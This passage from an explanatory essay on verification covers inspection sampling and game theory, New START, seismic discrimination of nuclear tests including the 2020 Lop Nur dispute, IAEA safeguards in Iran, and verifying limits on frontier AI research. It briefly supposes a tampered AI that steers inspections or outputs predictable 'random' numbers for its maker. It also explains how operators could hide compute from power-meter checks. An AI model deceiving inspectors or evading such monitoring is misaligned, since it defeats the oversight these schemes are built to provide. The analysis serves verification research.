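|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick radiation check | Half the can | Empty whole cans | 10 | 259 |
| Longer neutron measurement | 5% | Take just under half of each can | 21 | 133 |
| Laboratory analysis | 1% | Take just under 5% of each can | 201 | 15 |

Taking less than 1% from every can would not add up to 8 kg, so the three tests together cover every way of taking that much. The inspectors can pick the 133 and the 15 at random from the 259 cans they are already checking, and only the 15 need the slow, expensive analysis.

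Real instruments have no sharp cut-off, so the true chance of detection is harder to work out. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* estimates it by simulating diversions of up to two significant quantities with realistic measurement errors. Negotiators would probably need a similar simulation, and both sides would have to be able to run it.

### When the state can count the visits

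Inspections spread over a year raise a different problem, because the inspected state knows how many are left. Dresher also studied this as a game, and *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves a more general version. In the simplest case there are two months, one inspection and at most one violation. The state's payoff is 1 for a successful violation, −1 for a detected one and 0 for compliance.

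If the inspectors always come in the first month, the state will violate in the second, so the inspectors have to randomise. Let p be the chance that they come in the first month. A state that violates in that month has an expected gain of 1 − 2p. A state that waits can see whether the inspection has happened, violate safely if it has, and comply if it hasn't, so its expected gain is p. The two are equal at p = 1/3. The inspectors should therefore wait until the second month with probability 2/3, and even then the state's expected gain is 1/3.

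With twelve months and three inspections, von Stengel's formula gives an expected gain of 0.55, and with six inspections 0.18. A heavier penalty has a larger effect. If the penalty for detection is ten times the gain from success, three inspections a year hold the expected gain to about 0.05. Nobody can measure how much a government values a violation, so these figures indicate which factors matter but are not a forecast.

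If both sides choose in secret, the solution always includes some cheating. *Putting the Other Side “On Notice” Can Induce Compliance in Arms Control* reaches a similar result in another model, where none of the three equilibria guarantees compliance. The result changes if the inspectors announce the odds of inspection in advance and commit to a random schedule that both sides can verify. Von Stengel shows that the state then complies as long as any inspections remain, because raising the odds very slightly would make cheating a losing bet. *Inspection games*, a survey by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir that also covers auditing and environmental monitoring, finds that this kind of commitment fits inspections naturally.

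Once the last inspection is over, nothing deters the state from cheating until the new year. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could fix the frequency of inspections instead of their number. If each month has an independent chance f of an inspection, the state expects to lose by cheating when f times the penalty exceeds (1 − f) times the gain. If the penalty is ten times the gain, f has to be above 1/11, or about one inspection a year on average. If an inspection finds the violation only half the time, f has to double. The joint draw can decide these months too, since only the inspecting state knows the total until its inspectors arrive. Hosts would want a limit on visits, but with any limit, nothing would deter cheating after the last permitted visit.

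### Eighteen visits a year

New START set a fixed annual quota of inspections. Each side could make ten "Type One" inspections a year at sites with deployed weapons and eight "Type Two" inspections at sites with only non-deployed ones, according to the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that both sides used all 18 in the first year.

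The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts 35 Russian sites under the treaty, which allowed 18 inspections a year. Its predecessor, START I, allowed 28 a year for 70 sites. The rate therefore rose from 0.4 to about 0.5 visits per site, and the Center reaches "almost twice as many" only by counting each Type One visit as two of the older kind. If the Americans had picked 18 of the 35 sites at random each year, with every site equally likely to be chosen, they would have had a 51% chance of visiting a single site where Russia was cheating in any one year, and about an 89% chance over three years. If Russia had been cheating at two sites, the chance of visiting at least one of them in a year would have been 77%.

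The quota could also run low in the way Dresher's game describes. *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two* shows that by October 2012 the United States had used 14 of its 18 inspections, including nine of the ten Type One visits. One more such visit would have left Russia's missile and bomber bases free of inspections until February, and Russia could have worked this out. Satellite monitoring continued, so Russia would have had less of an opening to cheat than the game allows.

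### What the AI may choose

An AI may be able to identify suspicious cans or bases from shipping records and satellite pictures, so its suggestions are worth using. But if it chooses every inspection, the guarantee that random selection provides is lost. The inspected state might have tampered with the model, stolen a copy or learned its selection patterns from past visits, and it would then hide the empty cans where the model never sends inspectors.

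Suppose inspectors can check 259 cans, and they pick 200 at random and let the AI choose the other 59. If ten cans are empty, the random picks alone have about an 89% chance of including at least one, however bad or corrupt the AI is. The mixture beats 259 random picks only if the AI's picks include an empty can in at least 53% of the cases where the random picks miss. Inspectors can estimate the AI's success rate in those cases from exercises with planted fakes, and adjust the split. The random picks have to come from the whole list, including the cans that the AI rates as harmless.

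Targeted visits, like the questions about North Korea's map, reveal what the inspecting state suspects, because anyone who replays the record can see which cans were drawn at random. That state may sometimes prefer to leave a suspicious can to the random draw rather than target it.

The AI should not supply the random numbers either. Dice would be safer, because a tampered model could output numbers that look random but that its maker can predict. If the inspecting state used those numbers for step 2, its rival could work out the list of cans before the inspectors left home.

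## Telling underground nuclear tests from earthquakes

Underground nuclear tests stayed legal partly because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections to allow each year. In the winter of 1962–63, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three visits a year to the sites of suspicious tremors. The United States lowered its demand to seven, and neither government moved further. The treaty they signed with Britain in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

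A visit was more likely to find a test when fewer tremors were unexplained. If there were 70 unexplained tremors a year, one of them was a test, and inspectors chose among them at random, three visits would have had a 4% chance of finding the test, and seven a 10% chance. If better seismology had cut the unexplained tremors to ten, including the test, three visits would have had a 30% chance.

### How explosions and earthquakes shake the ground

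An underground explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction. This mostly produces P waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock along their direction of travel, as sound does to air. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other along a fault, which produces strong S waves that shake the rock from side to side. P waves arrive first because they travel faster. Both sources also send slower waves along the surface.

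In practice the two patterns overlap. Explosions produce some S waves by cracking the surrounding rock, and their P waves partly turn into S waves when they cross from one layer of rock to another. Earthquakes radiate waves unevenly, so some stations may record strong P waves and weak S waves from an ordinary earthquake. Seismologists therefore combine several *discriminants*, measurements that tend to differ between explosions and earthquakes.

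### Location and depth

A tremor's location alone can settle whether it was a nuclear test. In August 1997, American officials suspected that a tremor of about magnitude 3.3 was a Russian nuclear test on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. Closer analysis placed it under the Kara Sea, about 130 km from the test site. A smaller tremor had followed from the same area a few hours later, as an aftershock would. A panel of outside experts advising the CIA concluded that the first tremor was not a nuclear explosion.

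Depth can also rule out a test, since no state is known to have tested deeper than about 3 km. Seismologists estimate depth from the delay between the direct P wave and the one that first travels up and reflects off the surface. If the source is 12 km down and the waves travel at 6 km a second, the reflected wave travels up to 24 km farther and arrives about four seconds later. For a test at 600 metres, the delay is only 0.2 seconds, and the two pulses blur together. A clear late reflection is good evidence of an earthquake, but its absence doesn't show that the source was shallow.

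### Body waves against surface waves

Seismologists calculate one magnitude, mb, from P waves with a period of about one second, and another, Ms, from surface waves with a period of about 20 seconds. Each whole step on either scale means ten times as much ground motion. An explosion is brief and compact, so it produces much weaker surface waves than an earthquake with the same mb.

The test-ban treaty's data centre has used the line Ms = mb − 0.64 to separate explosions from earthquakes. Ms is surface-wave magnitude and mb is body-wave magnitude. North Korea's 2009 test had an mb of about 4.5 and an Ms of about 3.6. The line is at 3.86 for that mb, so the test falls on the explosion side. An earlier version of the rule, Ms = 1.25·mb − 2.2, puts the line at about 3.4 and would have placed the test on the earthquake side. A checker could have applied either formula perfectly without showing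 that its threshold was right, so states would need to test a proposed threshold on new explosions as well as old ones.

### P waves against S waves

For smaller events, the most useful measure is usually the ratio of P to S waves at frequencies above roughly six cycles a second. Explosions tend to have a higher ratio than earthquakes, but the rock between source and station also affects it, so analysts have to compare each event with earthquakes from the same area.

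Averaging readings from several stations greatly reduces misclassification. Suppose, with invented but plausible figures, that the logarithm of the ratio averages 0.6 higher for explosions than for earthquakes, and that readings at a single station have a standard deviation of 0.3. A threshold halfway between the two averages would misclassify about 16% of events of each kind. Averaging four stations with independent errors would reduce this to 2.3%, and nine stations to about 0.1%. The real improvement would be smaller, because waves to neighbouring stations pass through some of the same rock and so share some of their errors.

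### The moment tensor

A *moment tensor* describes the pushes and pulls at the source. It reduces to three numbers when the axes are suitably chosen. An ideal explosion is (1, 1, 1), an equal push along all three axes. An ideal earthquake is (1, 0, −1), a push along one axis and an equal pull along another, with no change in volume.

A source of (3, 2, 1) is a mixture. The average, 2, represents the expansion, and subtracting it from each number leaves (1, 0, −1). By one common measure, the explosive share is 2/(2 + 1), or 67%. A collapsing cavity has a negative share because the rock moves inwards. Seismologists used this kind of analysis to identify a collapse that occurred eight and a half minutes after North Korea's 2017 test.

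The limits in this table are approximate and depend on how close the stations are.

| Discriminant | Typical explosion | Typical earthquake | Where it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Less than 3 km | Often 5 km or more | Shallow events without a clear reflection |
| Surface-wave magnitude | About 1 unit below mb | Closer to mb | Below about magnitude 4, when noise hides the surface waves |
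| High-frequency P/S ratio | High | Low | Below about magnitude 3, unless several stations are close |
| Moment tensor | Large expansion | Almost no change in volume | Below about magnitude 3.5, or with stations on only one side |

### What the treaty's network can detect

The CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna, had certified 307 of 337 planned monitoring facilities by February (CTBTO, 2026). The plan includes 170 seismic stations. Most of the others detect sound in the air or sea, or test the air for radioactive particles and gases.

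Many of the seismic stations are arrays, or groups of sensors. Adding up the recordings from 16 sensors makes a signal 16 times as large but random noise only about four times as large, so the signal stands out up to four times as clearly. Software looks for moments when the ground suddenly moves more than its recent average. It then tries to match signals from different stations to a single source. To enter the official bulletin, an event normally needs matching signals from three or more of the 50 primary stations.

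The CTBTO says the network can identify events consistent with nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. A common formula for the magnitude of an explosion in hard rock is mb = 4.45 + 0.75·log₁₀(Y), where Y is the yield in thousands of tonnes. For 500 tonnes, it gives a magnitude of about 4.2. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) estimates that the bulletin becomes incomplete below about magnitude 4.0 in the region around Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. This threshold is close to the magnitude the formula gives for 500 tonnes.

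The bulletin lists more than 5,000 events in that region from 2003 to 2025, or about 220 a year. Nearly all must be earthquakes or industrial blasts, so even a good discriminant would raise false alarms. With the invented error rates above, a single station would wrongly flag about 35 events a year, while nine stations together would wrongly flag one every three or four years.

The data centre screens events of magnitude 3.5 and above and sets aside those whose depth or surface waves clearly point to an earthquake. The rest include many mine blasts and shallow earthquakes, so an event that stays on the list is not necessarily a suspected test. Osugi (2026) points out in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* that the treaty leaves the final judgement on any event to its member states and does not provide for calculating yields. A state that suspected a test could ask for an on-site inspection,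 which would need 30 votes in a 51-member council. Inspections are not possible until the treaty enters into force, and nine of the required ratifications are still missing.

### Searching old recordings for new events

Software can find weaker events by comparing new recordings with recordings of known events from the same place. It slides an old waveform along the new record and calculates how well the two match at each moment. Kitov writes that this can lower the detection threshold by a factor of about ten.

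Template matching suits a scheme with a capable generator and a simple checker. Kitov searched recordings from 21 to 23 June 2020 using 76 old events as templates. At 40 samples a second, three days of recordings contain about 10 million starting points, so 76 templates require nearly 800 million comparisons at each station. A checker would only have to repeat the comparisons for the match that the generator reported.

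But a single match is weak evidence, because Kitov set the threshold to allow about one detection a minute at each station. That gives 4,320 per station over the three days, most of which must have been accidental. Requiring consistent arrivals at several stations left 30 possible events. Twenty of them occurred between 06:00 and 15:00 UTC, which Kitov takes as a hint of mining and other industry. He did not identify any of the events as a nuclear test, and analysts had not yet reviewed them.

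Neural networks can learn to classify seismic events from examples. In 2019 the seismologists Lisa Linville, Kristine Pankow and Timothy Draelos reported about 99% accuracy in separating quarry blasts from earthquakes in Utah. Such results are hard to reproduce in other regions, because a network may learn features of the local rock or of local quarries' blasting practices instead of the physics of explosions. In 2022 Qingkai Kong and colleagues found that adding P/S ratios and another physical measure to a neural network made it more accurate in regions absent from its training data.

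A shortage of suitable examples limits all such methods for nuclear tests. North Korea is the only country known to have tested since 1998, and it has tested six times. The ten Chinese tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes from 4.9 to 6.5, according to a column from the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026). Even the smallest moved the ground about 140 times as much as a magnitude 2.75 event would have.

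### The tremor of 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, writes that this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory. China called the claim "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own testing.

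Eleven days later Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave some of the evidence. A station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 720 km away at Lop Nur. Al Arabiya English's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) quotes him as saying there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but "a singular explosion".

The CTBTO had said on 6 February that its stations detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion that day. On 17 February it said they had detected "two very small seismic events" at 09:18 UTC, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the size at which the network can identify a test, and the organisation said it had too little data to assess their cause with confidence. Osugi finds it unclear why the second statement came so much later. The two statements are compatible because a station can detect a tremor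 without providing enough data to classify it.

NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, also found the signal and reported that its P waves were strong compared with its S waves, which fits an explosion. But it warned that earthquakes can look the same when only one good station has recorded them, and it could neither confirm nor refute the American claim. Ben Dando, who heads NORSAR's seismology and verification work, said much the same to NPR in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*.

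Washington and NORSAR may agree about the waveform and still reach different conclusions because they started with different estimates of how likely a test was. With the invented 16% error rate for a single station, an explosion is about five times as likely as an earthquake to produce an explosion-like ratio. An analyst who began with a 1% probability that the tremor was a test should raise it to about 5%, while one who began at 50% should raise it to 84%. Secret intelligence could justify the higher starting point, but Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether the United States had any evidence beyond the public seismic data.

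### Where was it, and why were there two signals?

*China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a paper from the Berlin research institute SWP, goes further than NORSAR on several points. It places the event beneath the test site, describes the signals as two distinguishable explosions, and says they match neither a natural earthquake nor a typical mining blast. It suggests that the second signal came from an underground cavity collapsing after a nuclear explosion, but still finds the evidence inconclusive.

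The CTBTO's coordinates support these claims less well. Osugi puts both positions more than 100 km from the test site. They are also about 59 km apart, which would rule out the collapse of a single cavity if the coordinates were accurate, but they may not be. A single station estimates distance from the delay between P and S waves, and direction from the way the waves cross its sensors. At 720 km, a five-degree error in direction moves the estimated position by 63 km. The locations can therefore neither confirm nor exclude the collapse explanation, and small earthquakes often come in pairs too.

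Other evidence from that day is no more decisive. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing in the images that supported or disproved the claim. It also mentions a magnitude 4.1 earthquake about 200 km away, which the US Geological Survey placed at a depth of 10 km. The times match, so this is almost certainly the magnitude 3.87 event that Kitov found in the treaty organisation's bulletin, which puts it at the surface. Both depths are probably default values, so there was no reliable depth estimate even for an event more than ten times as strong as the disputed one.

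A magnitude 4.8 earthquake near Lop Nur in February 2022 was easier to classify than the 2020 event. It produced about 110 times as much ground motion, so many more stations could record it clearly. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that its waveforms resembled those of earlier earthquakes in the region more than those of past nuclear tests.

### How decoupling changes the claim

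The magnitude alone suggests a very small explosion. The hard-rock formula gives about 5 tonnes of TNT for a magnitude of 2.75. Osugi reports a NORSAR estimate of 3 to 15 tonnes, and SWP reports a State Department estimate of 10 tonnes. These figures agree fairly well, since an error of 0.3 in the magnitude would change the yield by a factor of about 2.5.

The United States claims that China hid a larger test by *decoupling*, which means setting off an explosion in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy turns into seismic waves. SWP calculates that an apparent yield of 10 tonnes could then mean an actual yield of 200 to 400 tonnes, more than SWP would expect from permitted experiments. But this argument assumes decoupling, which the seismic record alone can't show. Without that assumption, the same signal could come from a small chemical blast or an earthquake.

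On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada to improve its ability to detect decoupled nuclear tests. The data will help it check its models and refine its detection algorithms, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). The recordings should be useful because the explosion's cause and size are known. Applying them to Lop Nur will still require assumptions about different rock and a different kind of explosive. China would have more reason to accept the resulting methods if it could examine the raw recordings.

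### What a checker could recompute

A certificate for an event like this would contain the recorded waveforms, the stations' calibration data, the chosen time windows and the claimed ratio. The checker would verify the stations' signatures on the waveforms, filter the waveforms in the agreed way, measure the waves and compare the ratio with an agreed threshold. A few hundred lines of code could probably do this.

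It would also need to measure the noise before the event and answer "undecided" when the signal is too weak. Suppose the P waves measure 12 units and the S waves 8, but background noise could have changed either by 5. The measured ratio is 1.5, but the true ratio could be anywhere from 7/13 to 17/3, or about 0.5 to 5.7. If the threshold is 1, this recording can't show whether the event was a nuclear test or an earthquake.

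The states have to settle which stations, frequencies and time windows to use before anyone analyses the event. Otherwise a generator could try many combinations and report the one that suits its owner, as it could when searching plutonium accounts for suspicious patterns.

Such a certificate could have given Washington and Beijing the same ratio for the 2020 event, with the same stated uncertainty. It could not have established that the threshold was right for small events near Lop Nur, or that a cavity had muffled an explosion. Seismic waves also cannot distinguish a nuclear explosion from a chemical one of the same size. Radioactive gases or particles could, but Osugi notes that nobody has announced finding any from this event.

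An on-site inspection could look for such traces. The treaty limits an inspection to 1,000 square kilometres, with no two points more than 50 km apart. The CTBTO's two positions are 59 km apart, so one inspection could not cover both, and the United States would have to choose which to search.

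## Why the absence of secret activity cannot be fully certified

An inspection area of 1,000 square kilometres has a boundary, but the claim that a state has no hidden enrichment plant covers its whole territory. Iran covers about 1.65 million square kilometres, equal to 1,650 such areas, and a plant could fit into a single tunnel or warehouse. Like any claim that something does not exist, this one could be proved only by checking every place it covers, but inspectors have no agreed list of places to check. They can report only that they looked and found nothing, and the value of that report depends on how well they looked.

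### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, measured the declared reactor fuel and found nothing missing. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider access, and they discovered a large secret programme, part of it in other buildings at Tuwaitha. Iraq had been enriching uranium mainly with giant electromagnets, a method the United States had used for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned.

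The IAEA's main response was the Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts it also declares its uranium mines, its nuclear research, its production of centrifuge parts and every building on its nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two if they are already on the site, and wipe surfaces to check for tiny particles of uranium or plutonium. But to take samples somewhere the state has not declared, they have to name the place, and a state that can't let them in may offer samples from nearby instead.

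The agency also began to assess each state as a whole, which it calls the *state-level approach*. Analysts list the routes the state could take to get material for a bomb, such as a secret mine feeding a secret enrichment plant, and choose measures that could detect at least one step of each. If a route has three steps and analysts estimate that inspectors have a 50% chance of noticing each one, the estimated chance of noticing at least one is 87.5%, provided the chances are independent.

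### The broader conclusion

The strongest finding the IAEA issues is the *broader conclusion* that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" in a country. According to an IAEA (2025) report on Iran, this requires finding no diversion of declared material and no indications of undeclared material or activities. Because "no indications" describes only what the agency's staff saw, it takes judgment to draw a conclusion about all nuclear material in the country.

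The latest Safeguards Statement covers 2025. According to the Egyptian news site Elbalad, 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements, and 138 of them also had an Additional Protocol in force. The IAEA reached the broader conclusion for 75 of the 138. For the other 63, it concluded only that *declared* material remained in peaceful activities, because it was still evaluating whether there was anything undeclared. It reached the same limited conclusion for 32 states without a protocol, and no conclusion for 11 states with an outdated agreement for countries with little nuclear material. The IAEA also reached the broader conclusion for 75 states for 2024, including Morocco for the first time.

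Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) shows roughly how much work went into the 2025 findings. The agency bought more than 2,800 satellite images and collected nearly 1,000 samples, an average of about 15 images and five samples per state. Its 24,000 seal checks and 1,400 cameras mostly cover material that states have declared.

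### Iran since June 2025

In 2015 the Security Council asked the IAEA to report as soon as it had reached the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in Iran remained in peaceful activities (resolution reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). The agency has never reached it. A May 2025 report found that Iran had still not credibly explained undeclared nuclear material at three places (summarised in Nonproarchive, 2025). The IAEA linked all three to a secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Iran had cleaned up sites, but evidence of the old work remained about two decades later.

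On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The inspectors stopped work when the attacks began, and at the end of June the agency decided to withdraw them all for safety reasons. Iran and the agency agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo that September, but Iran declared the agreement void in November, according to the text of the IAEA's November 2026 report, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian.

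The inspectors have since visited undamaged sites, including the Bushehr power plant, but none of the bombed ones. So they cannot locate 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, or another 8,599.6 kg of lower-enriched uranium, as The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports. At 60%, the first stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. The IAEA would normally verify such material every month, but by November 2026 it had not done so for 17 months.

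Satellite images have helped only a little. The Los Angeles Times article *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) reports that the agency saw regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex near Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium. The agency also saw activity at two enrichment sites but could not tell its purpose.

One Iranian enrichment plant is declared but still partly secret. Iran told the IAEA about the new plant, at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing started. They still don't know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

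The November report states that the agency is "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". This is not an accusation. Fakti.bg's *No nuclear weapons found in Iran* reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has also said there is no evidence that Iran is building a bomb. Both statements can be true, because inspectors without access can neither find a diversion nor rule one out.

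### How much a clean search is worth

Suppose analysts believe there is a 10% chance that a state has a secret programme, and that their search would find such a programme 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. Among 1,000 such states, 100 would have a programme, and the search would miss ten of them. It would also find nothing in the 900 states without a programme. Ten of the 910 states where the search found nothing would therefore have a programme, so a search that finds nothing still leaves a probability of 10/910, or about 1.1%, that the state has one.

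A second, independent search with the same 90% chance of detection would find nine of the ten remaining programmes, leaving one among 901 clean results, or about 0.1%. But if both searches rely on satellite images and all ten missed plants are underground, the second search will miss them too and the probability will stay at 1.1%. If it found half of them, the probability would be about 0.6%.

This table shows the probability that remains after one clean search:

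| Probability before the search | Search finds 50% of programmes | Search finds 90% | Search finds 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 33% | 9.1% | 1.0% |

A program can do this arithmetic, but the starting probability, the detection rate and the degree of independence are all judgments. The detection rate is probably the hardest to defend. Analysts can test a search method only on secret programmes that were eventually discovered, and these may have been the easiest to find. An estimate of the IAEA's detection rate made in 1990 would not have counted Iraq as a miss, because its secret programme had not yet been discovered.

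Rival governments will rarely agree on the starting probability of a secret programme, but a certificate doesn't require them to. A clean search with a 90% detection rate divides the odds of such a programme by ten, whatever they were before. Odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 90, for example. The certificate could list the places searched, the methods, the results and the factor by which each search reduces the odds. The checker would confirm that the searches took place as planned and multiply the factors. Both governments would still have to agree on the detection rates and on which searches count as independent.

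The result also goes out of date. If the state has a 2% chance each year of starting a programme, the probability that one exists would rise from 1.1% back up to about 10.6% after five years without searching.

### Making the claim smaller

Since nobody can search everywhere, treaties try to reduce what inspectors have to search for. One way is to control an input that every violator needs. A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the Additional Protocol requires states to report exports of the specialised equipment that produces them. Iraq partly avoided export controls because the electromagnets it used to enrich uranium needed fewer parts that exporters were watching for. Controls also don't cover stocks that a state built up before the controls began, or parts it makes at home.

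Inspectors can also reconstruct past production from physical traces. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium, all in one operation in 1990. Inspectors can tell when plutonium was separated because plutonium-241 decays into americium-241, and chemical separation removes the accumulated americium. After one year there are about five new americium atoms for every 100 remaining atoms of plutonium-241, and after three years about 16. Samples from a single operation should all give the same age. The IAEA's samples gave several different ages, so North Korea must have separated plutonium more than once.

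A similar method uses changes in the trace elements in a reactor's graphite to estimate how much plutonium the reactor has made in its lifetime. This could expose a declaration that is far too low, but an error of 5% on 1,000 kg is 50 kg, or six significant quantities. Such methods also need a sample, so inspectors can't use them on a reactor they don't know exists.

The third remedy is to draw a boundary that inspectors can watch completely. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked every vehicle large enough to carry a banned SS-20 missile. The claim "No SS-20 leaves this factory" was finite because the inspectors could watch every exit, but it left open whether another factory was making the missiles. A treaty can narrow that gap by banning the item everywhere outside agreed sites, so that a single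 sighting elsewhere proves a violation, although a hidden item may still go unseen.

### Looking for forbidden AI research

A limit on AI would face the same difficulty, perhaps in a worse form. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers an agreement banning research likely to advance the most capable AI systems, and lists 28 mechanisms for verifying it. Scher says five of them are not verification in the usual sense but would still give states more confidence.

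| Target | Mechanisms | Examples | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence work, search warrants | Projects that nobody reports or suspects |
| Declared organisations | 12 | AI-assisted code review, resident auditors | Work outside those organisations |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training code, a list of approved models | Chips that nobody has declared |
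| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Tighter security for models and research secrets | Whatever has already leaked |

Specialised chips are the obvious input to control because only a handful of companies can make the most advanced ones, but some research needs only a few chips. Scher cites an earlier analysis of the new methods behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had created about half of these methods with less computing power than eight H100s, an Nvidia AI chip. Scher knows of no technique that could reliably find every cluster of that size worldwide.

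*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, which makes verification easier. Even for these projects, it treats ruling out hidden data centres as a separate problem from checking known ones. A ban on large training runs is therefore much easier to verify than a ban on research. Some research also becomes visible as it grows, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them.

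Expert staff are scarce too. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people do work that matters at the frontier, few enough for an agreement to keep track of many of them. Tracking them will help less as AI systems take over the research, because a secret project could then run with chips and very few people. It would also have fewer potential whistleblowers, and Baker and colleagues note that whistleblower programmes depend on how many accomplices a project has and how loyal they are.

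Rewards might still persuade someone to reveal secret activity. Scher uses the US Securities and Exchange Commission as a model. It gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Rewards can also cause disputes between rival states. When the United States offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, Tehran complained that the offer could tempt IAEA inspectors to spy for Washington.

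Forbidden research might also leave traces. A secret group could develop a new training method on a few chips of its own, but it would want a large cluster to get the full benefit. If inspectors review the code for every large run on declared chips, they may notice an unpublished method. An unexplained improvement in an AI system would be another clue. Neither clue is conclusive, because researchers can't yet reliably predict how good a model should be from what went into it, and the group might also have a large secret data centre.

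The list of approved models is the mechanism closest to a simple checker. A short program could check each model's hash against the list, but it would need a trustworthy report of what the chip was running. Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem, and no check on declared chips can rule them out.

### What a power meter can rule out

It is hard to establish that a chip is doing no hidden work, even when the chip has been declared. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) asks how much secret computing an operator could hide from inspectors who measure a chip's electricity use. The paper assumes that nobody can falsify the meter and that the declared work ran, but that the operator controls everything else. Inspectors would have to confirm by other means that the declared work ran.

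The operator can cheat because the energy an operation needs depends on the data. Multiplying zeros, for instance, switches fewer transistors than multiplying varied numbers. An operator could declare a job that might plausibly use a lot of energy, run it on data that needs little, and use the energy saved for hidden work without changing the total on the meter.

Two limits apply to the hidden work. It can use only the energy that the inspectors' uncertainty leaves free, and it has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Let h be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. The hidden work, measured against the same capacity, cannot exceed the smaller of these:

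- energy: h × (highest − lowest cost of a declared operation) ÷ (lowest cost of a hidden operation) + idle slack
- time: (1 − h) × relative speed of hidden operations

Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy used per operation on Nvidia's A100 chips. A declared operation in a common 16-bit number format took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). A hidden operation in a simpler 8-bit format took as little as 0.51 picojoules, and the chip can run such operations twice as fast. If declared work uses a fraction h of the chip's capacity, the energy limit on hidden work is about 2.14h + 0.26 times that capacity, where the 0.26 comes from uncertainty about the chip's idle power. The time limit is 2(1 − h). The two limits are equal at h = 0.42, where the meter alone can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's capacity. This is the most the operator could hide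 at any level of declared work, and it exceeds 1 because capacity is defined by the slower 16-bit format.

That is a worst case, and perhaps no real schedule can reach it. To see what a cheat could actually do, Kimpson and colleagues matched an honest run with a cheating run that drew the same total energy, and hid 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The true maximum for their setup is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

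The upper limit falls if inspectors know more or are willing to assume more. Each row keeps the conditions above it:

| Added condition | Most that could stay hidden |
|---|---|
| Inspectors have the meter and have checked the number format | 1.16 |
| They re-run the declared work on their own chips and know the operator's clock speed | 0.34 |
| The hidden work resembles one of two measured language-model computations | 0.071 |
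| The chip was never idle and cold during the measurement | 0.059 |

The largest reductions are the least secure. There is no ready way to measure the clock speed from outside, and without that measurement, re-running the work leaves the limit at about 1. The drop to 0.071 depends on an assumption about what the cheat wants to compute, which no instrument can confirm. The energy data also come from only one model of chip and were read from its built-in counter instead of an external meter.

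Kimpson and colleagues do not extend the limit to a whole data centre, so this estimate is only a rough illustration. Eight H100s can do about as many operations per second as 25 A100s. If the lowest figure, 0.059, applied to every chip on a site, about 430 declared A100s would be enough to hide the work of eight H100s. With the attack that Kimpson and colleagues carried out, about 60 would be enough.

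## What still has to be trusted: sensors, records and definitions

Kimpson and colleagues' limits on hidden computing assume that nobody has falsified the power meter. Every certificate depends on assumptions like this one. When the checker accepts the certificate showing that at most 5 kg of plutonium could be missing from two plants, both governments know that the arithmetic is right. To conclude that no more than 5 kg is missing, they have to believe four other things.

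| Assumption | How it could be false | Test or safeguard | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
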